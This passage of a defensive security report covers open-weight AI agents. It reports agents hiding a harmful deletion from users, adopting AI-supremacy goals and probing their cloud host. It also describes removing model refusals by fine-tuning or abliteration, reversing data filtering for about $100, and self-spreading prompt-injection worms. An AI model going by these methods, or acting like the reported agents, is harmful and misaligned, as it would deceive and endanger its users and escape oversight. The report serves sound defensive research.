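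Even if the two firewalls run identical rules, the one on the network survives because a different account controls it. Being in a separate box isn't enough, because if the same stolen password opens both the server and the network firewall, the hospital again has one point of failure. Where the accounts are separate, it makes sense to spend more on the outer defence. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gives similar advice in its undated *Defense in Depth*, where it says that stronger mechanisms are often more effective at the network boundary than on a user's desktop.

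Moving a defence elsewhere also gives it a new administrator, whom the hospital has to trust instead. In Yang's study, the service behind one hosted judge answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model version from the one Yang requested. Renting this judge as an outside layer would protect a hospital from an intruder on its own server but expose it to the vendor's changes to the model.

The test does not cover defences that nobody switched on. In Anthropic's evaluations, for example, the isolation had never been in place.

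### Layers that only delay

An attacker still needs time and skill to get through layers that share a weakness, and delay was the original purpose of defence in depth. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to armies that slowed an opponent with several lines of defence instead of relying on a single strong one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history, *Defense in Depth*, connects the term with the linked trenches of the First World War.

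Nuclear engineers adopted the language of "lines of defense" and emphasised that the lines should be redundant and independent. At the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, these lines included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. A 1957 government study of reactor accidents also called for multiple lines of defence, and the phrase "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared at Hanford a year later. In 1965, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship with four engines, which is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, and less likely still if the engines are of different types. But having four engines doesn't prevent a captain from deliberately turning them all off.

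Both ideas carried over into computer security. Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, credits the NSA with first applying the military strategy to networks. The agency's guidance recommends layers that each present "unique obstacles to the adversary", but also recommends layers as a way to raise the attacker's costs and risk of detection. Smith, by contrast, defines defence in depth by the independence of its layers. The multiplication rule holds only if the layers are independent, though layers that aren't can still be useful for delaying an attacker.

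The argument for delay is sound but limited. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that adding a layer helps whenever it blocks anything that the first one admits, and that correlation shrinks this gain without removing it. Delay is most useful against an attacker who does not yet control the node. Someone who can only email the hospital's agent has to get past its filter, prompt and permissions before he can reach the administrator's account. Defences on the server can therefore reduce *h* itself. If they halved it from 5 to 2.5 percent, total failure would fall to about 2.5 percent, a far bigger improvement than the sixth layer brought. Delay also helps when somebody is watching and can disconnect the server in time, or when the attacker is unskilled and will move on to an easier target.

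None of this applies to the stranger selling inference, who was the administrator from the start. The owner of the hijacked computer suspects nothing, so delaying the intruder by hours gives nobody a chance to respond. Open weights also let attackers share work, because if one skilled person removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result, the next attacker only has to download it.

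## Safeguards built into the weights

A weight-level safeguard is a protection that the developer trains into the model, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. It comes with the download, so copies on a hospital's server, a stranger's GPU and a hijacked computer all start with the same trained refusals. It is the only kind of protection that starts out in place on a hostile node.

How long it stays there depends on what it changed in the model.

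| Safeguard | What the developer does | What changes in the model | What an operator with full access can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Rewards the model for declining harmful requests | When it uses what it knows | Train or edit the refusals away |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains it against simulated attempts to alter it | How it responds to further training | Train for longer, or in a way the developer didn't simulate |
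| Unlearning | Trains the finished model to do badly on one subject | How easily it can reach what it knows | Bring the knowledge back with a little training |
| Data filtering | Removes dangerous text before training starts | What it knows | Supply the missing text |

### What refusals leave in place

A developer trains refusals by showing the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it when it declines. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what remains when somebody takes the refusals out. They used two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), and scored each model twice:

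effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the difference between the product of a model's accuracy and compliance before its safeguards are removed and the same product afterward. Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice exam of harmless questions that draw on knowledge that would also help a weapons maker. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers.

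Fine-tuning on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers removed the models' refusals. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, while the fine-tuned models complied with up to 95 percent. Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy, which on the biology questions ranged from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama to about 85 percent for the largest, with or without refusals.

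The gap therefore grows with size. If removing refusals raises compliance from 5 to 95 percent in both of those models, the small one goes from 0.03 to 0.52 and the large one from 0.04 to 0.81. The two look about equally safe with their refusals in place, so testing them as released misses most of the difference between them.

The product is a rough measure because a model that does well on harmless exam questions may still answer dangerous ones poorly. Dombrowski and colleagues also had to run the largest Llama as a compressed copy. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 points. Editing the weights directly, without any training, removed refusals and left those answers about as good as before.

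OpenAI got a similar result on its own model, gpt-oss-120b. Before its release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model further, rewarding compliance (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

Many operators won't have to remove the safeguards themselves. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

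### Protecting refusals from edits

The direct edit is called abliteration. An attacker compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction along which the two differ on average, and changes the weights so that the model can no longer use it. Software that automates the edit is freely available.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to leave the attacker with nothing to find. For each request, let *p* be the position of the model's internal activity along that direction. The two groups of requests are easy to separate when

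d = (mean *p* for harmful − mean *p* for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

is large. INSEP fine-tunes the model to make *d* small at many layers, while other terms in the training keep it refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Refusal then has to depend on something more complicated than a single direction.

Their benchmark tests seven defences, including their own, against five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth forces the model to begin its reply with words of agreement. The score multiplies three quantities: one minus the harm after the attack, the worst of three measures of how usefully the model answers, and the share of its general knowledge it keeps.

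INSEP averaged 0.80 on this score, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for the undefended models. Two published defences did worse than no defence. On Qwen 2.5-7B, an automated search for the best edit produced a harm score of 0.85 on the undefended model and 0.17 with INSEP.

Multiplying by usefulness mattered because some defences look excellent on harm alone. One reduced measured harm to 0.003 on the smallest Llama, but the model also refused 86 percent of harmless requests, which would make it of little use to a hospital.

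The INSEP result is promising but narrow. Brugere and colleagues tested their own method, and the attackers' sample prompts largely overlapped with those used in its training. They did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction on the defended model, or one who uses harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. The intruder on the hijacked computer could do either.

Another approach is to train backup neurons for refusal. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) retrain a model with its most important refusal neurons switched off, so that others have to take over. In tests on four sizes of Qwen 2.5, their strongest neuron-removal attack succeeded on 248 to 279 of 313 harmful prompts before retraining and on 9 to 30 afterwards. The backups provide defence in depth, but they are all in one file, so they share the weakness described in the last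 section, that one operator can retrain all the neurons together.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training tries to defend against an operator who trains the model to behave harmfully. Some methods aim to stop the model from learning the harmful behaviour. Others let it learn, but try to make the same training destroy its general ability, so that the attacker is left with a useless model.

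Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, survey fifteen of these defences and argue that each prepares for a limited attacker. One common design looks for weights θ that minimise

max L(θ + δ) + λL꜀(θ), with the maximum taken over every δ in Δ

L is the model's error in refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, L꜀ is its error on harmless tasks alone, and λ sets how much those tasks count. The disturbance δ might be a small change to the weights, and Δ is the set of disturbances the developer prepares for. Training makes the model withstand the worst disturbance in Δ, but after release the operator can change the weights in ways outside Δ. Other designs simulate a short attack, but the operator can run a longer one. The developer has to commit to a defense before the operator chooses an attack, which Zloczower and colleagues see as the basic problem.

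Researchers tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates, making 72 runs. The model became more harmful than it was at release in every run, and the average increase was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models scored within 0.013 of the undefended one.

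Ending above the starting point is a low bar for an attack, and the defences had some effect. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the attack made the model more compliant only by reducing its general ability. But the attack was simple. It used the same data and objective against every defence, whereas a real operator could adapt both.

Outside testers also tend to find less resistance than the developers of these defences claim. Developers often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. Casper and colleagues put the best result confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps, where a step is one update to the weights. Studies also use such different attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare, according to *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a shared set of tests.

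### Declining and lacking

Fifty-one examples can't teach a model much biology. If they are enough to make it answer questions it used to refuse, the knowledge must already have been in its weights.

On an untrusted node, a safeguard is harder to undo when the model lacks a capability than when it has the capability but declines to use it. An operator can undo a refusal just by changing when the model uses what it knows, but to add a missing capability, the operator has to find the missing knowledge and get it into the model.

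Unlearning aims to create a gap in a model's knowledge after training. One method pushes the model's internal representation of a dangerous subject towards random noise. Another, circuit breaking, moves the representation away from its original form. The model then does badly on questions about the subject, as if the knowledge had been removed.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method, and fine-tuned them on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The treatment quickly stopped working. The articles didn't contain the missing facts, so the models must still have had them. This kind of unlearning, like refusal training, hides knowledge without removing it.

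Filtering the training data works better because the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list compiled from biothreat-related papers, which removed about 8 percent of the main training set. For the last phase of training, a looser version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a biothreat knowledge test, and their knowledge of other subjects didn't measurably decline.

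The encyclopedia articles had no effect on these models. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the unlearning methods could withstand.

### The price of putting knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attack of ten thousand steps takes close to 10 hours on a single high-end GPU and costs about $50. They conclude that an attacker who has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model could reverse the filter for less than $100.

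One experiment used models that predict protein sequences, in five sizes up to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse on viral proteins but barely changed the rest of their performance. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 and took less than 0.5% of the computation used to train it, estimated by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The cost rose with size, so a much larger model might cost more to restore, but nobody has tested filtering and recovery on a model the size of GLM-5.2.

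In the newest results, combining filtering with active suppression makes it harder to train the missing knowledge back into a model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The researchers filtered medical documents out of the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

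| Model with about 1 billion parameters | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| The same filtering, followed by unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words and word fragments | 0.23 million |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the number of fine-tuning tokens required by 20, and its advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three at 113 million parameters. However, 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the number used to train the model, so an operator who can fine-tune at all can train on that many.

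These results also depend heavily on what is measured. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still resistant after 305 million. The studies differ in model size, subject and filter, and they also measure different abilities. A model may well learn to predict medical prose long before it can answer exam questions. A number of tokens or steps is therefore a useful measure of a safeguard's strength only when given with what the attacker was trying to recover.

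Filtering out only part of the training data on a subject may not reduce what a model knows about it. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that it still matched o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, on biology tests. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a model can learn a subject from the data that the filter leaves.

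Strict filtering is hard because somebody has to label the data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so dropping whole documents loses good text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative: steer dangerous knowledge into a chosen part of the model during training, then delete that part. In related work, this still worked when the labels caught only half of the harmful samples. A developer could publish the stripped version and keep the full one on its own servers for vetted users.

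None of this helps much against hacking, the most likely use of a hijacked computer. Filtering works best when a developer can leave out a whole field of science. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive security. The programming knowledge that lets GLM-5.2 write exploits also makes it a good coding assistant.

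### Handing the model a textbook

The obvious objection to filtering training data is that a model can still look up what was removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version, while the open-book version added the abstract, which contained the answer.

The filtered models did well when they were given documents on the subject. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the documents, because it interfered with their handling of the subject wherever the information came from. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the documents.

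So the objection is right about facts the operator can find in writing, but it is weaker for whole projects. The abstract gave the model the answer directly, which is the easiest case for an attacker. A person planning something dangerous would have to know what to search for, judge which sources to believe and fill in what those sources leave out. O'Brien and colleagues also note that if a search tool can find the information, so can the person using it, and in that case the model adds less.

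Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and models may well differ in the same way. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Any estimate of how much protection missing knowledge gives is a guess until someone compares models with and without that knowledge on a long task, using the same search tool.

The gpt-oss study offers some indirect evidence. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a budget of perhaps millions of dollars, and trained the model with a web browser and specialist biology data. Its scores rose on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. At least for a model from 2025, book knowledge seems easier to learn from documents than practical judgement.

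### How much credit to give

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to assess the range of variants that others could make from a model, and warns that current safeguards typically fail somewhere in that range. A defender should assess the same range for any node it can't inspect.

| Safeguard | Credit on the hospital's server | Credit on an untrusted node |
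|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | One layer against people who can only send text | None |
| Tamper-resistant training | The same, and perhaps slower loss of refusals during fine-tuning | A delay of unknown length |
| Unlearning | One layer, until somebody fine-tunes the model | None |
| Data filtering | Ignorance that survives unrelated fine-tuning | A small extra cost for the attacker, in the filtered subject only |

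Refusals are worth having on the hospital's server because they can stop a patient or a bored employee from getting openly dangerous answers. They do little against an emailed request for the agent to forward one patient's record, because nothing in the request looks dangerous. Fine-tuning the model on the hospital's own letters can also weaken refusals unintentionally, so the hospital should test them again before using the new version.

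Filtering suits the hospital better. It survives ordinary fine-tuning, and a doctor who needs the agent to discuss a paper on a filtered subject can give it the paper, so the open-book result that weakens filtering on the hijacked computer is an advantage here.

Defenders should assume that a model running on a stranger's GPU or a hijacked computer will never refuse, even though some models have refused in tests of self-replication. Filtering offers a little protection, since an attacker needs data, some skill and perhaps $100 to reverse it. That protection disappears if the attacker can download a restored copy or an unfiltered model of similar ability. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, its tests showed that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most biology evaluations.

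The best way to find out what the worst variant of a model can do is to build it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the deliberately harmful versions and judged them below its "High" risk level in both biology and hacking. As far as Casper and colleagues know, no other developer of a leading open-weight model has reported fine-tuning tests of this kind before release. For most models an unknown node might run, the defender has to estimate how capable the worst variant could be, and should err on the high side.

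A government estimating the total harm from millions of downloads can still reasonably take refusals into account, because some people who would misuse a model will never bother to alter it. The hospital can't rely on refusals when an unknown machine tries to connect, because it can't tell whether the operator has altered the model.

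## Defences an operator can apply to its own node

The hospital has many more options on its own server than against a machine it doesn't control. It can check the model file before loading it, decide what the agent may read and write, and watch the agent while it works. These are operator-side defences, so they work only while the hospital keeps them on.

### Checking the model file

The hospital can start by comparing the hash of its download with the one the developer published. If they match, it has the developer's file, because nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash when the hash function is modern. The hospital can also repeat the check whenever the server restarts, which would catch a change made after installation. This takes about six minutes for 744 gigabytes on a disk that reads two gigabytes a second.

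A matching hash is reliable only if the published hash is genuine. An intruder who takes over the developer's account on a download site can replace the file and the hash together. Digital signatures let the hospital detect this. The developer signs the hash with a private key that it keeps somewhere else, and the hospital verifies the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who has the account but not the private key can't produce a valid signature for his own file. The hospital still depends on having the right public key and on the developer keeping the private key safe.

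Neither check shows how the model behaves. If someone tampers with a model before publication and the developer doesn't know, the developer will sign the tampered model. If a stranger fine-tunes a model and signs the result, the signature proves only that the stranger vouches for it. The hospital should also insist on a file format that holds only numbers and labels, so that loading the file can't run hidden code.

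### Comparing with a clean copy

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Further training may not remove it. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which dormant behaviour that researchers had trained into models persisted through safety training.

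If the hospital has a copy it trusts, it can compare the two. Suppose a supplier offers a version of GLM-5.2 tuned for medical letters. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones shows which layers changed and by how much, but harmless tuning changes weights too. The hospital can also give both models the same prompts and compare their replies. This is a good way to find broad changes, such as lost refusals or worse answers, and a poor way to find a backdoor. If a trigger appears in a share *q* of possible test prompts, the chance that *n* random prompts all miss it is

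(1 − q)ⁿ

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt per million, a test of 10,000 prompts will miss it 99 percent of the time, and an attacker can choose a rarer trigger. If the backdoor was already in the original release, both copies contain it and comparing them won't reveal it.

Many tuned models circulate as adapters, small files of weight updates that an operator loads on top of a base model. A common design writes the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, two thin matrices with a shorter side of 16 hold about 131,000 numbers in total, instead of 16.8 million. The operator has to hash the adapter separately, since a correct hash for the base model doesn't cover anything loaded on top of it.

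Adapters are easier to inspect than whole models because the operator can switch the adapter off and compare against the model without it. The operator can also use the adapter's matrices, B and A, to calculate the most it could change a layer's output for an input of a given size. A certificate based on this limit would cover every input, including triggers that nobody thought to test. However, a small change can still do a lot of damage. For example, abliteration removes a model's refusals by altering each matrix along only one direction.

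### How one message becomes a standing order

An agent can follow an attacker's instructions even if its model has not been tampered with. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, keeps an agent's identity, working rules and memories in plain text files and adds them to the system prompt at the start of each session. An attacker who adds a sentence to one of these files can therefore instruct the agent in every later session.

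To test this, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm* (originally titled *ClawWorm*), built a message that spreads itself. The message contains a request for an agent to add some text to its configuration file. The agent follows that text when it next starts, and passes the message on to other agents it talks to. The message completed all of these stages in 63 percent of 2,250 trials, which used an isolated network, unmodified OpenClaw and five open-weight models. The rate ranged from 40 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent for MiniMax-M2.5. For GLM-5, the model that GLM-5.2 builds on, it was 56 percent, but 90 percent when the message arrived inside an add-on package. In all of 90 further trials, the text was still in the file after five restarts.

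Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, reduce attacks of this kind to three events in order:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

Here W(f) is a write that puts an attacker's text into a file f, R(f) is a later read that loads the file into the model's context, and A is a dangerous action, such as sending a message or running a command. The symbol ≺ means "comes before". Weeks may pass between the write and the read, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss the connection. An operator can stop the attack by blocking any one of the three events.

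### Warnings in the system prompt

The easiest defence is to tell the agent what to look out for. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that a three-sentence warning worked very well against mind viruses. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. To find effective ones, they had a model rewrite candidate prompts over many generations and kept the versions that spread best.

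One experiment put six agents on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. Five had ordinary instructions, while the sixth had the mind virus in its system prompt and could only message the others. The experiment used two layouts, one where the sixth agent could reach all five colleagues and another where it could reach only one, which could reach the rest. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file at the end clearly argued for the idea.

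The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Harmless ideas spread more easily, to both Haiku and Gemini. Adoption was low in the layout with a single colleague in the middle, because the idea had to spread in two steps. Some of the Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy abandoned the project and wrote scripts to preserve the idea. In one of 20 runs, an agent started probing the cloud service it was running on.

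A second experiment tested whether an idea could last through a series of short meetings. Two agents talked for ten turns each, then the software wiped their conversation and left only their files. Each newly infected agent then met agents with clean files, and the researchers repeated this for up to ten hops. Some ideas survived all ten hops but changed. One message about AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the call to treat each new agent as real and ask it to do the same.

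Messages that asked for a specific action, from saving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files, spread at a fairly steady rate from one agent to the next. Sonnet 4.6 was immune even when the researchers put the message in its identity file. It deleted the message and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so when its identity file was blank. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, so a more capable model isn't always safer. Agents with tasks to do spread the messages less, mainly because they focused on the work and neglected to pass the messages on.

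The warning had by far the largest effect. It told agents that self-spreading ideas were going around, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. With the warning in the identity file, the action messages stopped spreading completely, and some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to clean up its own file. The researchers then repeated their search against agents that had the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, no message had spread further than one hop.

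This search was run only on Haiku 4.5, which was already fairly resistant. The method also tends to produce messages that openly ask the reader to pass them on, which is what the warning describes. A message that worked less obviously might get through.

Written warnings did much worse against AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of instructions drawn from what OpenClaw users had published, on four open-weight models:

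| Instructions to the agent | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| General caution about links, commands and outside messages | 55% |
| The same, plus a rule that outside content is data and never instructions | 53% |
| The same, plus a rule against changing its own files at an outsider's request | 37% |

The strictest rule failed in these runs because it often ended up in the same file as the attacker's text, where the model treated both as equally authoritative and followed whichever was more specific.

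Several differences could explain why a warning worked in one study and not in the other. None of the OpenClaw rules described self-spreading messages. The AgentWorm message looked like a routine setup step, and an infected agent could make up to three attempts. The studies also used different models, and neither tested the other's warning. The hospital should add the three sentences, which takes little effort, but because its model is open-weight, it would be safer to plan for a figure closer to 37 percent than to zero.

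There is little sign of such messages spreading in public so far. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts up to March 2026 from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found about 2,000 that tried to start something like a mind virus, most of them written by a handful of accounts, but no convincing case of one spreading from agent to agent.

### Protecting the files an agent starts from

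A file that the agent can't change stays intact even if someone persuades the agent to edit it. The experiment with short meetings suggests which files are most important to protect. The table shows the results of meetings between an infected agent and a clean one, grouped by where the infected agent had stored the message.

| Where the message was | Share of infected agents | Passed it on | Didn't really try | Tried, but the other agent resisted |
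|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The software showed the agent the identity file at the start of every session, but the agent had to open any other file itself. Agents with the message in another file usually missed or ignored it. If locking the identity file cut every infected agent's chance of infecting each agent it met to 17 percent, it would have to meet about six others, instead of two, to infect one on average. This is a rough guess, because the researchers never locked the file and the agents that chose to store the message elsewhere may have been more doubtful from the start.

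Zha and Wang propose sealing such files, so that the agent has no permission to write to them and only an administrator can change them, through a signed update. This would inconvenience the hospital very little, since its agent's identity and basic rules should rarely change.

Sealing only the identity file would leave many other ways to plant text. In three open-source agent programs, Zha and Wang found 31 files or stores whose contents persist between sessions and later reach the model. Five enter the system prompt. The other 26, including lists of scheduled tasks, enter the user prompt, where Zha and Wang report, without giving figures, that models obeyed planted text more often. The hospital can't seal the task list, because the agent has to update it.

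An operator can also let the agent write anything and then discard the changes. Zhang and colleagues compared this with OpenClaw's more prominent control, which restricts the commands an agent may run.

| Stage of the attack | No control | Commands restricted | Disposable sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text saved in the configuration file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful action carried out after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
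| Message passed on in a new conversation | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the harmful action but did almost nothing to stop the attack spreading, because agents save files with a separate tool. The disposable sandbox ran all of the agent's tools inside a container and deleted the container's files when the session ended. This stopped the spread for every model and every version of the attack.

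It would also delete anything useful the hospital's agent had saved, unless the hospital provided another way to keep it. Zhang and colleagues got the zero in the last row by looking for spread in a new conversation, after the sandbox had already discarded the attacker's text. When Zha and Wang disabled file writing on another agent program, the message could no longer persist, but an agent could still pass it on. So a sandbox probably prevents lasting infection but still lets an agent forward something harmful in the session where it first reads it.

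### Tracking what the agent has read

Zha and Wang's full design, RTW-A, keeps track of where text came from. The agent program labels a file as tainted if its contents came from outside, or if the model wrote it after reading something untrusted. Four mechanisms use these labels:

1. Sealed configuration keeps the agent from changing the files that define its identity and rules.
2. The re-entry rule blocks the program from showing the model a tainted file while the model still has dangerous permissions. Ordinary software may still process the file if it returns only a short, fixed result, such as "valid" or an error code.
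3. Typed memory puts everything the model wants to remember into a waiting area that it does not see automatically. An entry moves into trusted memory only if it has an approved format, source and scope, carries little authority and expires soon enough. The model can propose entries but can't approve them.
4. Capability attenuation takes away dangerous permissions once the model has read anything untrusted. It can still summarise, classify and extract information. To send a message, run a command or change trusted memory, it needs approval or a fresh session.

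Suppose someone emails the hospital's agent with an instruction to copy every patient letter to an outside address. As soon as the agent opens the email, it loses permission to send anything. If it tries to save the instruction to its memory, the entry fails the format check, because the approved formats have no place for standing instructions. If it saves the instruction in an ordinary file, that file gets a taint label, and a later session with full permissions can't open it. The program enforces these restrictions from outside the model, so they don't depend on the model's ability to tell instructions from data.

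The re-entry rule has a simple formal version. Take everything that happens to a file f and keep only R, the reads that expose it to the model, and W, the writes that may bring in tainted text. The sequence is safe if it has the form

R\*W\*

which means any number of reads followed by any number of writes. No exposed read may come after a tainted write.

Zha and Wang present a proof that, under these rules, no attacker-controlled content can complete the chain W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A through any sequence of files or agents. They call this theorem No Persistent Worm Propagation. The proof has two cases. If the attacker's text is already in a file and a session with full permissions tries to read it, the program blocks the read because it follows a tainted write. If the text is arriving for the first time, say in an email, there was no earlier write, so the program allows the read but then removes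 the permissions needed for any dangerous action. Whatever the model writes next carries a label, so the first case then applies. Sending the text through several files or agents doesn't help the attacker, because each step falls under one of the two cases.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The program intercepts every read that reaches the model and every dangerous action.
- Labels last from one session to the next, and stay with a file when someone renames it.
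- The program knows at the start which files are clean.
- Anything the model writes after reading untrusted text counts as tainted, and only something outside the model can remove the label.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the difficulty is in meeting them. The first assumption fails, for example, if the agent can open files through a command line that the program doesn't supervise. The proof also assumes that the program refuses dangerous actions outright, but the design lets a person approve them, so a tired administrator who approves everything would undo the guarantee.

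The theorem doesn't cover every harm the hospital might want to prevent. An agent that has lost its permissions can still write summaries, so a hostile email could lead it to give a doctor a misleading one, which could harm the patient even though the chain is incomplete. The design would also be awkward for an agent that reads the appointments inbox, because the agent would lose permission to answer any emails as soon as it read the first one. An ordinary program could get around this by extracting the patient number and requested date, checking their format, and passing only those to a fresh session that can book appointments.

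Zha and Wang tested the defence on one of their three agent programs. They report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting normal work, but they give no success rates or measurements of delay. The design is promising but still needs an independent test.

### Goals that start inside the agent

Labels track text from outside, so they don't help if an agent that has read nothing suspicious writes down a bad goal of its own. Das and colleagues tested this with 20 scenarios and 11 models. In each scenario, one agent had a harmful or unwanted goal but lacked the tools or the opportunity to act on it. Later, a second agent with normal instructions and an unrelated task inherited the first one's memory.

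In one scenario, an agent with read-only permission came to see a folder as a security risk and left a note. A second agent, whose routine job gave it permission to delete files, found the folder and deleted it, along with the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

The second agent carried out the goal in 58 percent of runs when the first agent's prompt stated it explicitly, in 18 percent when the prompt described only what the first agent cared about, and in none when the prompt was ordinary. In about half of the successful runs with an explicit goal, the second agent's replies to the user didn't reveal what it had done, so the hospital should log its agent's actions as well as its replies.

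The researchers tried two defences on 156 combinations of scenario and model. Without any defence, the goal got through in 71 percent of runs. A second model that read each note before storage, and discarded suspicious ones, reduced this to 34 percent. Across the full set of scenarios, this filter worked much better against clearly harmful goals, such as destroying a backup, than against merely unwanted ones, such as leaving bad results out of a report. The success rate fell from 48 to 14 percent for harmful goals and from 68 to 40 percent for unwanted ones. Notes that carry unwanted goals are harder to catch because they can pass for office policy.

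Removing the memory tool brought the rate down to 11 percent. It didn't reach zero because agents in 74 percent of sessions wrote the goal into ordinary files instead, but the later agent often failed to find or open the file. Agents in *Mind Viruses* similarly overlooked messages stored outside the identity file. The effect varied a lot between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped passing goals on in all 15 scenarios where it had done so with memory, while Gemini 3.6 Flash stopped in only one of the scenarios where it had.

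Waiting or upgrading the model doesn't reliably stop these notes from working either. In five of eight tests in which the memory kept growing, the goal was still almost fully effective after 100 unrelated sessions. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on a note from an earlier copy of itself in one of eight runs, but on a note from the weaker GPT-5 Mini in five of eight. If the hospital replaced its checkpoint after discovering a backdoor, it would also need to delete whatever the old model had written.

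These experiments show that a goal can survive in an agent's notes, but not how often agents develop such goals. Das and colleagues searched for prompts that would produce the behaviour and built situations in which it could succeed. Training might also produce bad goals that affect an agent's behaviour differently from goals in a prompt.

Zha and Wang's theorem doesn't apply here because there is no attacker. A note from an agent that has read only trusted material carries no taint label. The format check would still keep free-form orders out of trusted memory, but the agent could write the same orders in an ordinary file. The zero-trust rule of giving each session only the permissions its task requires would help more. In the folder scenario, the second agent's job was to save changes to a project, so it didn't need permission to delete anything. Das and colleagues suggest going further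 and checking whether each action makes sense for the current task, but they did not test such a check.

### Monitoring activations

An operator who runs an open-weight model can also read its activations, the numbers each layer produces. This is one advantage over buying answers from somebody else's server, where the customer never sees the activations.

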